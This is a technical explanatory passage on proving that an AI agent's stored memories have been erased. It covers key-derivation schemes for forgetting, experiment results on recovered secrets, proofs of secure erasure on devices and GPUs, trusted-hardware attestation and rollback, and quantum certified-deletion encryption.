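*k*ₒ = HKDF(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂ ‖ … ‖ *k*ₘ ‖ *F*(*S*, *t*ₒ); *I*ₒ)

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the parents' keys, ‖ joins values end to end, and *I*ₒ is a public text that includes the item's label. HKDF is a standard function for making a key from other secrets, and nobody can compute its result without all of them.

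Suppose the invoice agent wrote its summary with the supplier's email and a purchase order in view, and later used the summary to write a general rule about freight charges. The manufacturer then punctures the email's label. Without the email's key, nobody can compute the summary's key, which is needed to compute the rule's key. The manufacturer doesn't need to find the summary or the rule, or even know they exist. The purchase order stays readable. Because each derived item has its own label, the manufacturer could instead puncture only the summary's label, which would disable the summary and the rule but keep the email readable.

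Linera treats embeddings similarly. It encrypts them in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all the items in it. Forgetting one item makes every old copy of its group unreadable, including those in backups, and the software builds a new group from the remaining items.

Ameur and colleagues prove that the scheme protects forgotten items even from an attacker who obtains every file ever stored and the current secret, provided the attacker never saw the secret as it was before the deletion. An old copy of *S* would unlock everything again. Linera saves the new secret in a fresh file that replaces the old one, but an SSD might keep the old version. Ameur and colleagues suggest storing the secret in a dedicated security device or in a file sealed by the computer's security chip. They also argue that an operator could show that no key for a forgotten message exists anywhere, but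 their proof doesn't establish this because it assumes that nobody kept an earlier secret.

### What an attacker could recover

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on the ten conversations in which they had planted 71 secrets, using a seven-billion-parameter model to write the memories. They asked the system to forget the messages containing the secrets, then examined every file using the current keys.

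| How the system forgets | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| One key per item | 67 |
| One key per period | 67 |
| Key depends on the three most similar items the model saw | 13 |
| Key depends on everything the model saw | 0 |

These counts include partial recoveries. A secret counted as recovered if a readable memory derived from it still mentioned its topic, or if the researchers could use its embedding to pick it out from 99 decoys. With one key per item, the exact secret was still readable in a memory in 60 of the 67 cases. Separate keys did remove the leftovers in deleted database space, so only the model's own copies remained.

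The 13 recoveries in the fourth row came from an attempt to save memories by guessing which items had mattered. The three items the program chose did not include the message with the secret, so no exact secret survived, but some summaries still mentioned the topic.

If the software works correctly, the design guarantees the zero in the last row, so the experiment mainly tests the software. The result was also zero for smaller models from two families. None of the models had more than seven billion parameters, and larger ones might copy secrets more or less often, which would change the other rows.

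Encryption also has to cover every place where the software stores text, and an operator could easily miss one. For example, the delete function in the memory product Mem0 writes the deleted text into a history table. In a test with 60 messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in its history database. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0, they had to keep that history out of the files altogether. They then found no secrets, but only three of the 130 memories were still readable.

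### The cost in lost memories

Mem0 lost so much because it shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so each memory depends on all ten, even if it concerns only one.

A simple formula predicts the loss. Suppose a memory depends on *f* original messages, directly or through earlier summaries, and users ask the system to forget a random fraction *p* of all messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − *p*. The memory stays readable only if all *f* survive, and the probability of that is about

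(1 − *p*)ᶠ

If users delete 1 percent of messages (*p* = 0.01), a memory made from four messages survives with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, so the agent loses about 4 percent of such memories. For a memory made from 130 messages, the probability is 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27, so the agent loses about 73 percent of them.

The measurements agreed closely with the formula. In one arrangement, the model summarised whole sessions and could see earlier summaries. In the other, it saw only four messages at a time.

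| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of source messages | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Predicted loss when users delete 1% of messages | 77.2% | 3.8% |
| Measured loss at 1% | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Measured loss at 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer quality before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |

The prediction for whole sessions is an average over memories with very different numbers of sources, so putting 181.5 directly into the formula would give a higher figure. Answer quality is a score out of 100 for how closely the wording of the agent's answers matches the correct answers.

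Writing from short passages therefore made deletion take much less work and slightly improved the answers. But it also made the model copy 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, instead of 60, so an agent that works this way needs linked keys even more.

The operator can also have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. For memories of whole sessions, deleting 1 percent of messages lowered answer quality from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of 169 affected sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the score back to 27.9.

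This loss doesn't matter to a company that is erasing the whole agent, but it would matter if the manufacturer kept the supplier notes for a new agent and had to forget one supplier. The formula assumes that users delete messages at random, but one supplier's emails tend to appear in the same sessions, so forgetting them would probably destroy fewer memories than the formula predicts. A general note about freight that drew on all the suppliers would still be lost.

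### What no key can reach

Ameur and colleagues identify three kinds of copy that no storage scheme can erase. A model's weights may already contain the information, for instance because someone trained the model on it. Another source may repeat it. If a user mentions a door code in two messages and asks the system to forget one of the messages, the other still contains the code. And someone may have copied the information out of the system before the user asked it to forget.

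The scheme also has narrower gaps. It doesn't protect whatever is in working memory at the moment of deletion. The links between items aren't encrypted, so an attacker can see that a forgotten message existed and how many memories came from it. Linera also needs access to the whole prompt. If a tool passes a document to the model by another route, Linera won't record that document as a parent, and memories based on it will stay readable after the document is deleted.

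### Destroying the invoice agent's root key

Suppose the manufacturer encrypted the invoice agent's memory in this way from its first day and kept *S* in a security device. To retire the agent, the manufacturer can destroy *S* and clear any keys still in the software's working memory, without having to puncture each label in turn.

Destroying the key would deal with copies that other methods couldn't reach. The storage firm's nightly backups would become unreadable the same day, although the files might remain for another 270 days. Old versions of the database on an SSD and a forgotten copy on a test server would become unreadable too. An administrator who restored the database two months later would get only encrypted data. But if the nightly backup had included the key, the restoration would bring back the supplier notes.

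The manufacturer could then sign a statement that everything encrypted under this key since a given date became unreadable at a given time, provided that no copy of the key survives. Records from the security device could show when it created and destroyed the key, and whether its settings allowed anyone to export the key. The claim that no copy survives is much easier to defend for a 32-byte key than for the whole agent, because the key may never have left the device, whereas the agent's notes went to several organisations.

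If the company turned encryption on only in the agent's second year, the statement couldn't cover the old drive in the cupboard. It also wouldn't cover anything that left the encrypted store in readable form, such as prompts in the model provider's logs, invoice details in the adapter or the sub-agent's version of the dispute summaries. The company's accounts presumably still contain the original invoices, which repeat many of the same facts.

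Destroying the key also does not show whether the no-action claim is true. If the agent's task history is in the same encrypted store, the manufacturer should contact the bank and the supplier before it destroys *S*.

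## Can a machine prove to an outsider that it has erased its memory?

Suppose one of the manufacturer's suppliers wants evidence that its notes are gone from the server that ran the invoice agent. The manufacturer can say that it wiped the server or destroyed the key, but the supplier would have to trust that claim. Researchers have developed two ways for the machine to supply evidence. In a proof of secure erasure, a device convinces an outside verifier that it has filled its memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old. The second way uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can sign a report stating which software runs there, and the verifier infers from the software what happened to the data.

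### Filling the memory with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the first proof of memory erasure for small devices, such as the wireless sensors that monitor power grids and water pipes. A sensor may have picked up malicious software, which its owner wants to remove remotely before installing a new program. Earlier methods required the device to return a checksum of the program in its memory, but attackers could defeat some of them by compressing the legitimate program and hiding their own code in the freed space.

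Perito and Tsudik don't look for malicious code at all. They overwrite everything. For a device with *n* bits of writable memory, the simplest version works like this:

1. The verifier sends the device *n* random bits.
2. The device writes them into its memory, over whatever was there.
3. Once it has received the last bit, the device reads all *n* bits back and returns them.
4. The verifier compares them with its own copy.

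Nobody can compress random bits, so a device that returns enough of them to fill its memory must have used its whole memory to hold them, however fast the device is.

Returning all the random data doubles the traffic, so a shorter reply would be better. A hash, a short fingerprint of the data, wouldn't prove erasure, because a device could update the hash as each piece arrived, throw the piece away and keep its old contents. Perito and Tsudik instead ask for a message authentication code, a fingerprint that also depends on a key, and use the last bits of the random data (at least 128 of them) as the key. The device can't start the calculation until those bits arrive, and by then it must have stored everything that came before.

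To save more time, the device can compute the code over a random sample of blocks, which the verifier chooses after sending the data. If *m* of the device's *d* blocks still hold old data and the verifier samples *t* blocks, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *m*/*d*)ᵗ

In Perito and Tsudik's example, a device has 5,120 blocks and keeps old data in 51 of them. With a sample of 512 blocks, the formula gives about 99.4 percent. (The paper prints 99.94 percent, which appears to be a slip.)

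The full version was tested on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. Instead of random data, the verifier can send an encrypted copy of the device's new program, which looks random to the device, and reveal the key after the proof.

The device can't overwrite all of its memory, because the erasure program has to sit in read-only memory and needs a few hundred bytes of working memory while it runs. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the code too, since its contents should be predictable.

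### Growing the data from a short seed

Sending a message as large as the memory is tolerable for a sensor but slow for a server. In later protocols, the verifier sends a short random seed, and the device uses it to compute the data that fills its memory. This is safe only if the device can't discard part of this data and quickly recompute it when the verifier asks for it.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace this approach to work by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs in 2011. It uses a graph, a set of points with one-way arrows between them and no loops. The device computes a label for each point *v* from the labels of the points whose arrows lead to it:

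ℓ(*v*) = *h*(*v* ‖ ℓ(*v*₁) ‖ … ‖ ℓ(*v*ₖ))

Here *h* is a hash function that depends on the seed, *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the points with arrows to *v*, and ‖ joins values end to end. The device stores enough labels to fill its memory, and the verifier asks for a random selection of them.

If the device needs a label it has discarded, it has to compute that label again, and it may first have to recompute other discarded labels. Designers choose graphs that still contain a long chain of arrows after many of the points are removed. Each hash in the chain depends on the result of the one before it, so extra processors can't do the steps at the same time. A device that discards labels to save memory therefore takes noticeably longer to respond.

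The computing time in the 2011 protocol grows with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory quadruples the work. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias made the growth nearly proportional, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, or 256 bytes on a device with 8 kilobytes. An honest device overwrites the other 7,936 bytes too, but the proof doesn't rule out a device that passes the test and keeps them.

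### The isolation assumption

All of these protocols fail if the device can use another computer. A rigged device could forward the random data to a laptop, have the laptop compute the reply, and send that reply to the verifier without erasing its own memory. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the proof.

One proposal is to jam other radio signals so that the machine can't get help from another device while it proves erasure. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some wireless bands. The paper also proves, in a formal model of such protocols, that no protocol is secure if a helper can be as close to the verifier as it likes, but that a secure one exists if every helper has to stay beyond some minimum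 distance.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between the device and an outside helper to verify erasure without isolating the device. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each reply. The deadline gives the device long enough to look up a block but not to fetch it from a helper further away. The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power, and can send the device anything before the questions start and between them, as long as it is too slow to help answer a question.

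In the version that fills the memory with random data, the chance of cheating is easy to estimate. If the device reserves a fraction *f* of its memory for old data, about the same fraction of the blocks will be missing. Leaving out some small correction terms, the chance that it answers all *r* questions correctly is at most

(1 − *f*)ʳ

A device that keeps 10 percent of its old contents and has to answer 71 questions has a 0.9⁷¹ ≈ 0.0006 chance of going undetected, which is less than one in a thousand. If the device keeps only 1 percent, it would take almost 700 questions to bring that chance down to one in a thousand.

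This is a weakness when the old data is small, as an agent's often is. Suppose a device has 8 kilobytes of memory, divided into 256 blocks of 32 bytes, and keeps an encryption key in one block. Under the theorem, its probability of passing 71 questions can be as high as (255/256)⁷¹, or about 76 percent. In a larger memory, that limit is close to 100 percent. Perito and Tsudik's code over the entire memory would expose the missing block, but only on an isolated device.

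The verifier also has to know which device is replying. Bursuc and colleagues leave this to a separate check, such as looking at the device. A cloud customer can't see the device, so a provider could answer from an empty machine while the one holding the supplier notes kept running.

### Seven protocols on three small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues made the first direct comparison of these protocols. They programmed seven of them on three microcontrollers (simple one-chip computers), which connected by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away that acted as the verifier. One of the seven, Karame and Li's 2015 protocol, was meant to be a more efficient version of Perito and Tsudik's. The times below are for erasing 2 kilobytes on the first two devices and 8 kilobytes on the third, with the fastest hash function for each.

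| Protocol | Filling | Share erased | Formal security proof | Withstands a distant helper | Seconds on the three devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Sent in full | All | No | No | 2.9 / 2.4 / 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | Sent in full | All | No | No | 2.9 / 2.4 / 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | From a seed | All | Yes | No | 10.0 / 3.2 / 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | From a seed | 1/32 | Yes | No | 16.7 / 5.1 / 1.3 |
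| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Sent in full | 90% | Yes | Yes | 6.8 / 6.8 / 29.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, main graph | From a seed | 90% | Yes | Yes | 31.1 / 13.3 / 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | From a seed | 90% | Yes | Yes | 18.3 / 9.3 / 7.2 |

Gil-Pons and colleagues chose the 90 percent threshold as a reasonable compromise, because verifying that 99 percent had been erased would take hundreds of questions. With 8 kilobytes and 71 timed questions, a device that kept more than a tenth of its memory would pass at most once in a thousand attempts.

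No protocol was best on every device. The 2011 protocol's computing time grows most steeply with memory size, but it was among the fastest because the devices had so little memory. Sending the data in full worked well on the two devices with a simple Bluetooth module, but was slow on the third and most powerful, where every message passed through more layers of Bluetooth software. The choice of hash function also made a large difference. On the second device, the 2011 protocol took 3.2 seconds with one function and 80.7 seconds with another, but nobody had yet thoroughly analysed the security of the faster one.

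These tests measured speed. Each program erased one fixed block of memory, and the third device had 88 kilobytes of data memory, 11 times as much as the largest block. Erasing more risked overwriting memory that the program was using. Gil-Pons and colleagues expect that securely erasing a slow device's full memory could take several minutes.

These proofs cover the memory that programs on one device can address. Gil-Pons and colleagues and Bursuc and colleagues both say they do not aim to make data unrecoverable by forensic methods. This hardly matters for removing malicious software, since code that the processor can't reach can't run, but it matters for confidential notes, because an SSD can hold old copies in areas that no program can reach. The verifier also needs to know the device's true capacity, which on a flash drive is usually more than the advertised figure.

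### Trying it on AI hardware

Most interest in using these proofs on AI accelerators comes from people who work on verifying international AI agreements. If two rival countries agreed to limit what their data centres may run, each would want to know that the other was not hiding an extra model in unused memory. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes memory wiping as an optional addition to monitoring the data centre's network traffic.

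The most detailed experiments so far come from the engineering company Amodo Design. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that the company's engineers first tried a seed-based protocol, following Bursuc and colleagues, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached SSD. The hardest part was managing which memory they could safely overwrite, and mistakes crashed the machine.

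They then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs could compute the labels. Most labels are only intermediate steps that the device discards. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) with a single graph takes 4.4 billion stored labels but 9.1 trillion computed ones, or about 61 hours of work. Splitting the memory into pieces, each with its own smaller graph, reduces this a great deal. The pieces can't be too small, though, because recomputing a discarded label must still take longer than the deadline allows. With a deadline of one millisecond and a processor that computes 40.9 million hashes a second, a rigged machine could compute

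40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900

hashes before its time ran out. The engineers therefore used graphs in which recomputing a label for that processor takes at least 65,536.

*Memory Wipes* projects from these smaller tests that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a unit of one of Nvidia's newer systems, would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disks. The test SSD began at its advertised speed but slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling its one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes. The paper corrects an earlier version that left out part of the security requirement. It reports no timings for the challenge phase, in which the verifier asks for the labels.

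A data centre also makes the isolation problem worse, because its machines are closely connected. Cankaya puts a read from a server's own memory at roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and a read from another server over a fast network at one to two microseconds. A deadline of one millisecond would stop a server from recomputing a label, but it leaves time for hundreds of network reads, so the server could still fetch the label from another server. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a timing check over the network can tell one server's memory from another's. The alternatives are to unplug the server or, as samdorey proposes, to wipe every connected machine at once. Network switches also have memory, and how to wipe it is still an open question.

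In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on an Nvidia H100. They put 60 gigabytes of random data in the GPU's memory and at unpredictable moments asked for a hash that depended on it. When the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a language model too large to fit beside the data pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay. The researchers say the test isn't a cryptographic proof, and they didn't measure how often it would give a wrong result.

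Such tests suit a search for a hidden model, which takes up many gigabytes, but are much less useful for a retired agent. Amodo's engineers expect less than one gibibyte of a system to remain unwiped, mostly because of drivers and the operating system. That space is negligible for a large model but could hold several hundred thousand pages of supplier notes.

### What a processor's signature covers

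A trusted execution environment lets the verifier check which software had access to the data, instead of testing the memory. The verifier then relies on that software to have deleted the data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's protected mode, describes how this check, called remote attestation, works on a GPU. The manufacturer gives each chip a built-in secret key and a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. The GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware (the basic software that controls it) to produce a second key for signing reports. Each measurement is a hash, so changing the firmware changes the result. The verifier checks that the certificates are valid and that Nvidia has not revoked them, then checks the report's signature and compares the measurements with published reference values.

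The main processor produces a similar report about the program or virtual machine in its own protected area. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI models across both kinds of processor, uses the two reports together. The machine collects the evidence and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a policy and returns the result. The system's own checks added about 1 percent to the time that attestation already took.

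A verifier also has to check that the report is new. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design for renting computers from strangers. In each round, the verifier sends a new random number that the machine has to include in its signed report, so a report saved from an earlier round would contain the wrong number.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes GPU protection as limited to workloads on a single GPU, which would exclude many large models. But Nvidia has announced a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. Attestation in this mode covers all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, though the links between the GPUs are left unencrypted to improve performance. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, but an agent like the manufacturer's needs far fewer.

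### A service built to keep nothing

These signatures identify software but don't cover a deletion, so someone has to establish separately that the software deletes what it should. In their survey, Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between evidence that a program ran correctly and evidence that copies are gone.

The easiest software to check is a service that never saves anything. The customer's device first verifies the attestation, then encrypts its request with a key that exists only inside the protected area. The service decrypts the request there, runs the model, encrypts the reply and clears the memory it used. It has no code for writing requests to a disk or log, and administrators have no way to log in. When the machine restarts, it creates new keys, which cannot decrypt earlier traffic. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a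 phone, has a similar design.

The customer can rely on the software's fingerprint only if outside experts can read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with that fingerprint. The measurement also has to include everything that could affect the data. If it covers the operating system but not a logging tool that starts later, the report will be accurate, but the prompts may still end up in a log.

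Erasure is harder to prove for an agent than for a single request because an agent is supposed to remember things. *MemTrust* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's memory system inside a trusted execution environment. The system encrypts the memory on disk, using a separate key for each document, conversation or fact, and keeps the keys in a vault inside the environment. It deletes an item by destroying its key. It also summarises memories inside the environment, so no readable notes leave during that step.

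This is cryptographic erasure with better evidence, since attestation can show that the approved software was managing the keys. But each item has its own key, so summaries stay readable after their source is deleted. Ameur and colleagues designed Linera to prevent this.

### What the verifier has to trust

The evidence depends on the chip that signs it, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the protection properly and to certify only genuine chips. If someone extracts a signing key from one chip, they may be able to sign a report for software that never ran. The software must also have no flaws that would leak data, and it must run on a machine that nobody has tampered with.

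Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly exploited chip flaws to break protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. They also cite 2025 work in which researchers with physical access to servers broke such protections at low cost, and they note that Nvidia considers advanced physical attacks out of scope. Physical attacks are a particular problem for evidence of deletion because the person with physical access is usually the operator, whose claim the verifier wants to check.

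*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes guarding the building as well, by combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and door controls that third parties can inspect. Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept even that, since each would have to trust chips from the other's supply chain. But a supplier could reasonably accept an attestation that a government would reject, because a customer like the manufacturer probably wouldn't take a server apart to keep notes about freight charges.

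### Restoring an older state

Another weakness can be exploited without breaking the chip. A protected area has little or no permanent storage, so software that needs to remember something after a restart encrypts its state and saves it on an ordinary disk. The machine's owner controls that disk. The owner can't read the file or change it unnoticed, but can copy it and later put the old copy back, which is called a rollback.

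Suppose the invoice agent's memory runs in a trusted execution environment. On Monday the software deletes everything about one supplier and saves its state to a new encrypted file. On Tuesday the manufacturer switches the machine off, replaces the new file with Sunday's, and starts it again. The software can decrypt Sunday's file because it wrote it, so the supplier's notes are back. Attestation still succeeds because the software is the approved version. The random number in the attestation report proves that the report is new, but doesn't show how old the data is.

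Destroying individual keys doesn't prevent this if the software saves its key vault in the same way, because the copy saved on Sunday still contains the key that the software destroyed on Monday.

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up, stored where the owner can't reset it. Each time the software saves its state, it increases the counter and writes the new value into the file. If Sunday's file has the number 41 and Monday's has 42, the software will reject Sunday's file on Tuesday because the counter is at 42. Some security chips include such a counter, but they can be slow and may wear out if the software updates them constantly. Another option is to keep the counter on several other machines, which then also have to be trustworthy.

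The counter stops the approved software from using the old file, but the file still exists. After the agent is retired, the safest step is to destroy the key that encrypts its saved states. This isn't always possible. In Intel's SGX, an early and widely studied design, the processor can derive that key from a secret built into the chip and the measurement of the software. It derives the same key whenever the same software runs on the same chip, so there is no stored key to destroy. An operator who expects to retire an agent should get the key from an outside service that releases it only to attested software and can later delete it.

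### Choosing between the two

| | Proof of secure erasure | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | The device was using all or most of its addressable memory for new data | A genuine processor was running particular software |
| Why the old data should be gone | The device had no room left for it | The software's code deletes it |
| What it covers | One device, including data from programs nobody remembers | Only data that stayed in the protected area or left it encrypted |
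| Preparation | None during the agent's life, but the device must stop other work | The agent must have run there from the start |
| What the verifier assumes | Known device and memory size, and no helper that can reply in time | Honest chip maker, secret signing key, sound software, physical security |
| What can defeat it | A nearby helper, hidden storage, or old data small enough to escape the questions | A stolen signing key, a physical attack, or a rollback |
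| Use on AI hardware | Early experiments and projections | Commercial products |

If the manufacturer ran the invoice agent's memory database on its own server, a proof of secure erasure is feasible in principle. The supplier could send an auditor to watch someone unplug the network cable and connect the auditor's laptop. The auditor would then know which device is replying and, if the server has no wireless connection, that it is isolated. Next, the auditor could have the server compute a code over its entire memory. But no standard product does this for an ordinary server, and the server's SSD would still need one of the sanitisation methods for flash drives.

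The model provider couldn't do the same, because filling a GPU's memory with random data would interrupt its other customers. It could offer attestation, but only for requests that the agent had sent to a protected service. An attestation signed after the retirement can't cover the ten months of ordinary requests before it. Even if both machines pass the check, either could have sent a copy of the notes elsewhere before it began.

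## Can cryptography prove that no copy was kept?

Suppose the storage firm copied the invoice agent's backup to a spare disk last month. It can still delete the original today, complete a sanitisation certificate and pass an inspection of the drive. A firm that never made a copy would produce the same evidence, so the manufacturer can't tell whether a copy was kept.

### Copying first and deleting afterwards

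To state the argument more precisely, let firm A delete its only copy of the data and then answer a verifier's questions. Firm B first writes a copy somewhere the verifier can't see, then does everything that A does. For every possible record *m* of the messages between the firm and the verifier,

P(*m* | B) = P(*m* | A)

Any test that accepts A will therefore accept B just as often. More elaborate proofs don't help, because B has all the information A had and can prove anything A can. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011) calls it trivial to show that ordinary software can't be protected against copying. *Weakening Assumptions for Publicly-Verifiable Deletion* (Bartusek, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) says that deletion of ordinary data can be proved only if the server is honest.

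Encryption only postpones the problem, since B can keep its copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

The argument has three premises: the firm can copy the data exactly, it has somewhere to hide the copy, and nothing stops it from following B's procedure. A proof of secure erasure counters the second premise by limiting the available storage, and trusted hardware counters the third by restricting which software can read the data. A verifier who watched every network connection and every removable disk could also rule out a hidden copy. But none of these safeguards can rule out a copy made before the safeguard was in place.

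### An example with eight qubits

The first premise does not hold in quantum mechanics. A qubit, such as a single photon, can carry a bit in either of two ways, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring it in the basis the sender used gives the correct bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and destroys the original bit. The recipient can't copy the qubit and try both bases, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

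*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) turned this into an encryption scheme whose recipient can prove deletion. Suppose the manufacturer wants the storage firm to keep one secret bit. The manufacturer prepares eight qubits, randomly choosing four to carry key bits and using the other four for checking.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
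| Purpose | Key | Check | Check | Key | Check | Key | Key | Check |
| Basis | Comp. | Had. | Had. | Comp. | Had. | Comp. | Comp. | Had. |
| Bit sent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Firm's result if it measures everything in the Hadamard basis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The manufacturer also sends one ordinary bit,

*c* = message ⊕ *H*(key bits) ⊕ *u*

where ⊕ adds bits so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, *H* is a hash function and *u* is a random bit. In this example *H* simply adds the key bits, giving 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. If the message and *u* are both 1, then *c* = 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1. The decryption key, which stays with the manufacturer, contains the positions, the check values and *u*. Anyone who has both the qubits and this key can measure the key positions in the computational basis and work out the message.

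To delete the message, the firm measures all eight qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, 00110101, as its certificate. The manufacturer checks only positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, finds the 0, 1, 0 and 1 it expects, and accepts. Measuring the other four qubits gave random values and destroyed the key bits they held. If the decryption key leaks later, the firm will learn *u* and which positions mattered, but without the sum of the four lost bits it still can't tell whether the message was 0 or 1.

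A dishonest firm could measure everything in the computational basis instead. It would have the key bits, but its values at the check positions would be random, and all four would match with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With 100 check positions, the probability is about one in 10³⁰. The firm could instead cheat on only one qubit, and in this small example it would pass the check three times out of four. But it would learn at most one of the four key bits, and the sum of all four would remain random. This is why the scheme hashes the key bits instead of using them directly.

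Broadbent and Islam's full scheme handles longer messages and tolerates some errors, since real devices are noisy. Their proof also covers subtler attacks, using an uncertainty relation for *n* qubits. Leaving out a small allowance for failure, the relation is

*H*min(*X* | *E*) + *H*max(*Z* | *Z*′) ≥ *n*

*X* and *Z* are the results the manufacturer would get by measuring in the computational and Hadamard bases, *Z*′ is the firm's certificate and *E* is everything the firm kept. The first term measures how hard it is to guess *X* from *E*, and the second measures how much information is needed to correct *Z*′ into *Z*. If the certificate is almost perfect, the second term is close to zero, so the first must be close to *n*, and the firm can do little better than guess *X* at random. The manufacturer checks only some positions, but the firm doesn't know which ones, so the checked positions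 are a fair sample.

### What happens if the key leaks

Broadbent and Islam define security as a game. An opponent chooses a message, and a challenger encrypts either that message or a string of zeros. The opponent returns a deletion certificate, receives the decryption key and guesses which of the two the challenger encrypted. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the certificate passes and the opponent answers "the message" when that is correct, and *p*₀ the probability of the same outcome when the challenger encrypted zeros. The scheme is secure if

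|*p*₀ − *p*₁| ≤ η(λ)

where η becomes negligible as the security parameter λ grows. This holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

The definition limits the chance of both passing the check and knowing the message, so a passing certificate doesn't guarantee that the message is gone. In the eight-qubit example, the firm that measured everything in the computational basis would pass one time in 16, and could then read the message once the key leaked. With enough check positions, this becomes too rare to matter in practice.

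The key must also stay secret until the firm has produced the certificate. Broadbent and Islam note that someone with both the key and the ciphertext could decrypt the message without disturbing the ciphertext, then produce a convincing certificate. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) also notes that a valid certificate can still be obtained after decryption. According to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026), certified deletion depends on different parties holding the ciphertext and the key.

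Even a successful deletion can leave evidence that the data existed. Cakan, Goyal and Raizes observe in *How to Delete Without a Trace* that in earlier schemes for deletable signatures, a user who deletes a signature can keep irrefutable evidence that someone signed the message. They construct signatures without this weakness, although their proof uses an idealised model of hash functions.

### Practical forms of encryption

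The 2019 scheme needs a new secret key for every message and a quantum channel to send the message, and only someone with the secret key can check the certificate. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) extended certified deletion to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for the owner of a key. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (Poremba, 2022) did the same for homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on data without decrypting it.

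These kinds of encryption depend on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, so the guarantee can't hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power from the start. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) gives a general method for achieving a weaker guarantee. If the opponent's computing power is limited until it produces a valid certificate, no amount of computing afterward will recover the message. A later breakthrough against the cipher therefore wouldn't reveal the deleted message, though it could reveal the contents of a copied ordinary encrypted backup.

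Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed the need for the customer to own quantum equipment. The customer exchanges ordinary messages with a quantum server, which ends up holding a state of the form

|0, *x*₀⟩ + (−1)*ᵖ* |1, *x*₁⟩

This is a superposition, a quantum combination of two possibilities. A special function maps the inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁ to the same published output, and finding both inputs is infeasible without a secret. The bit *p*, which masks the message, sets the sign between the two halves to plus or minus. To delete the message, the server measures the state, which destroys *p* and yields one of the inputs. That input is the deletion certificate. Anyone can check it against the published output, so a supplier or auditor could verify the deletion without knowing any secrets. The customer can also retrieve the message while deleting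 it from the server.

Uploading with ordinary messages weakens the guarantee, because those messages determine the quantum state and the server can keep them. Kalai and Raizes therefore think it unlikely that any such scheme could protect deleted data against unlimited computing power. Their scheme protects it against efficient quantum computers, even if the decryption key leaks.

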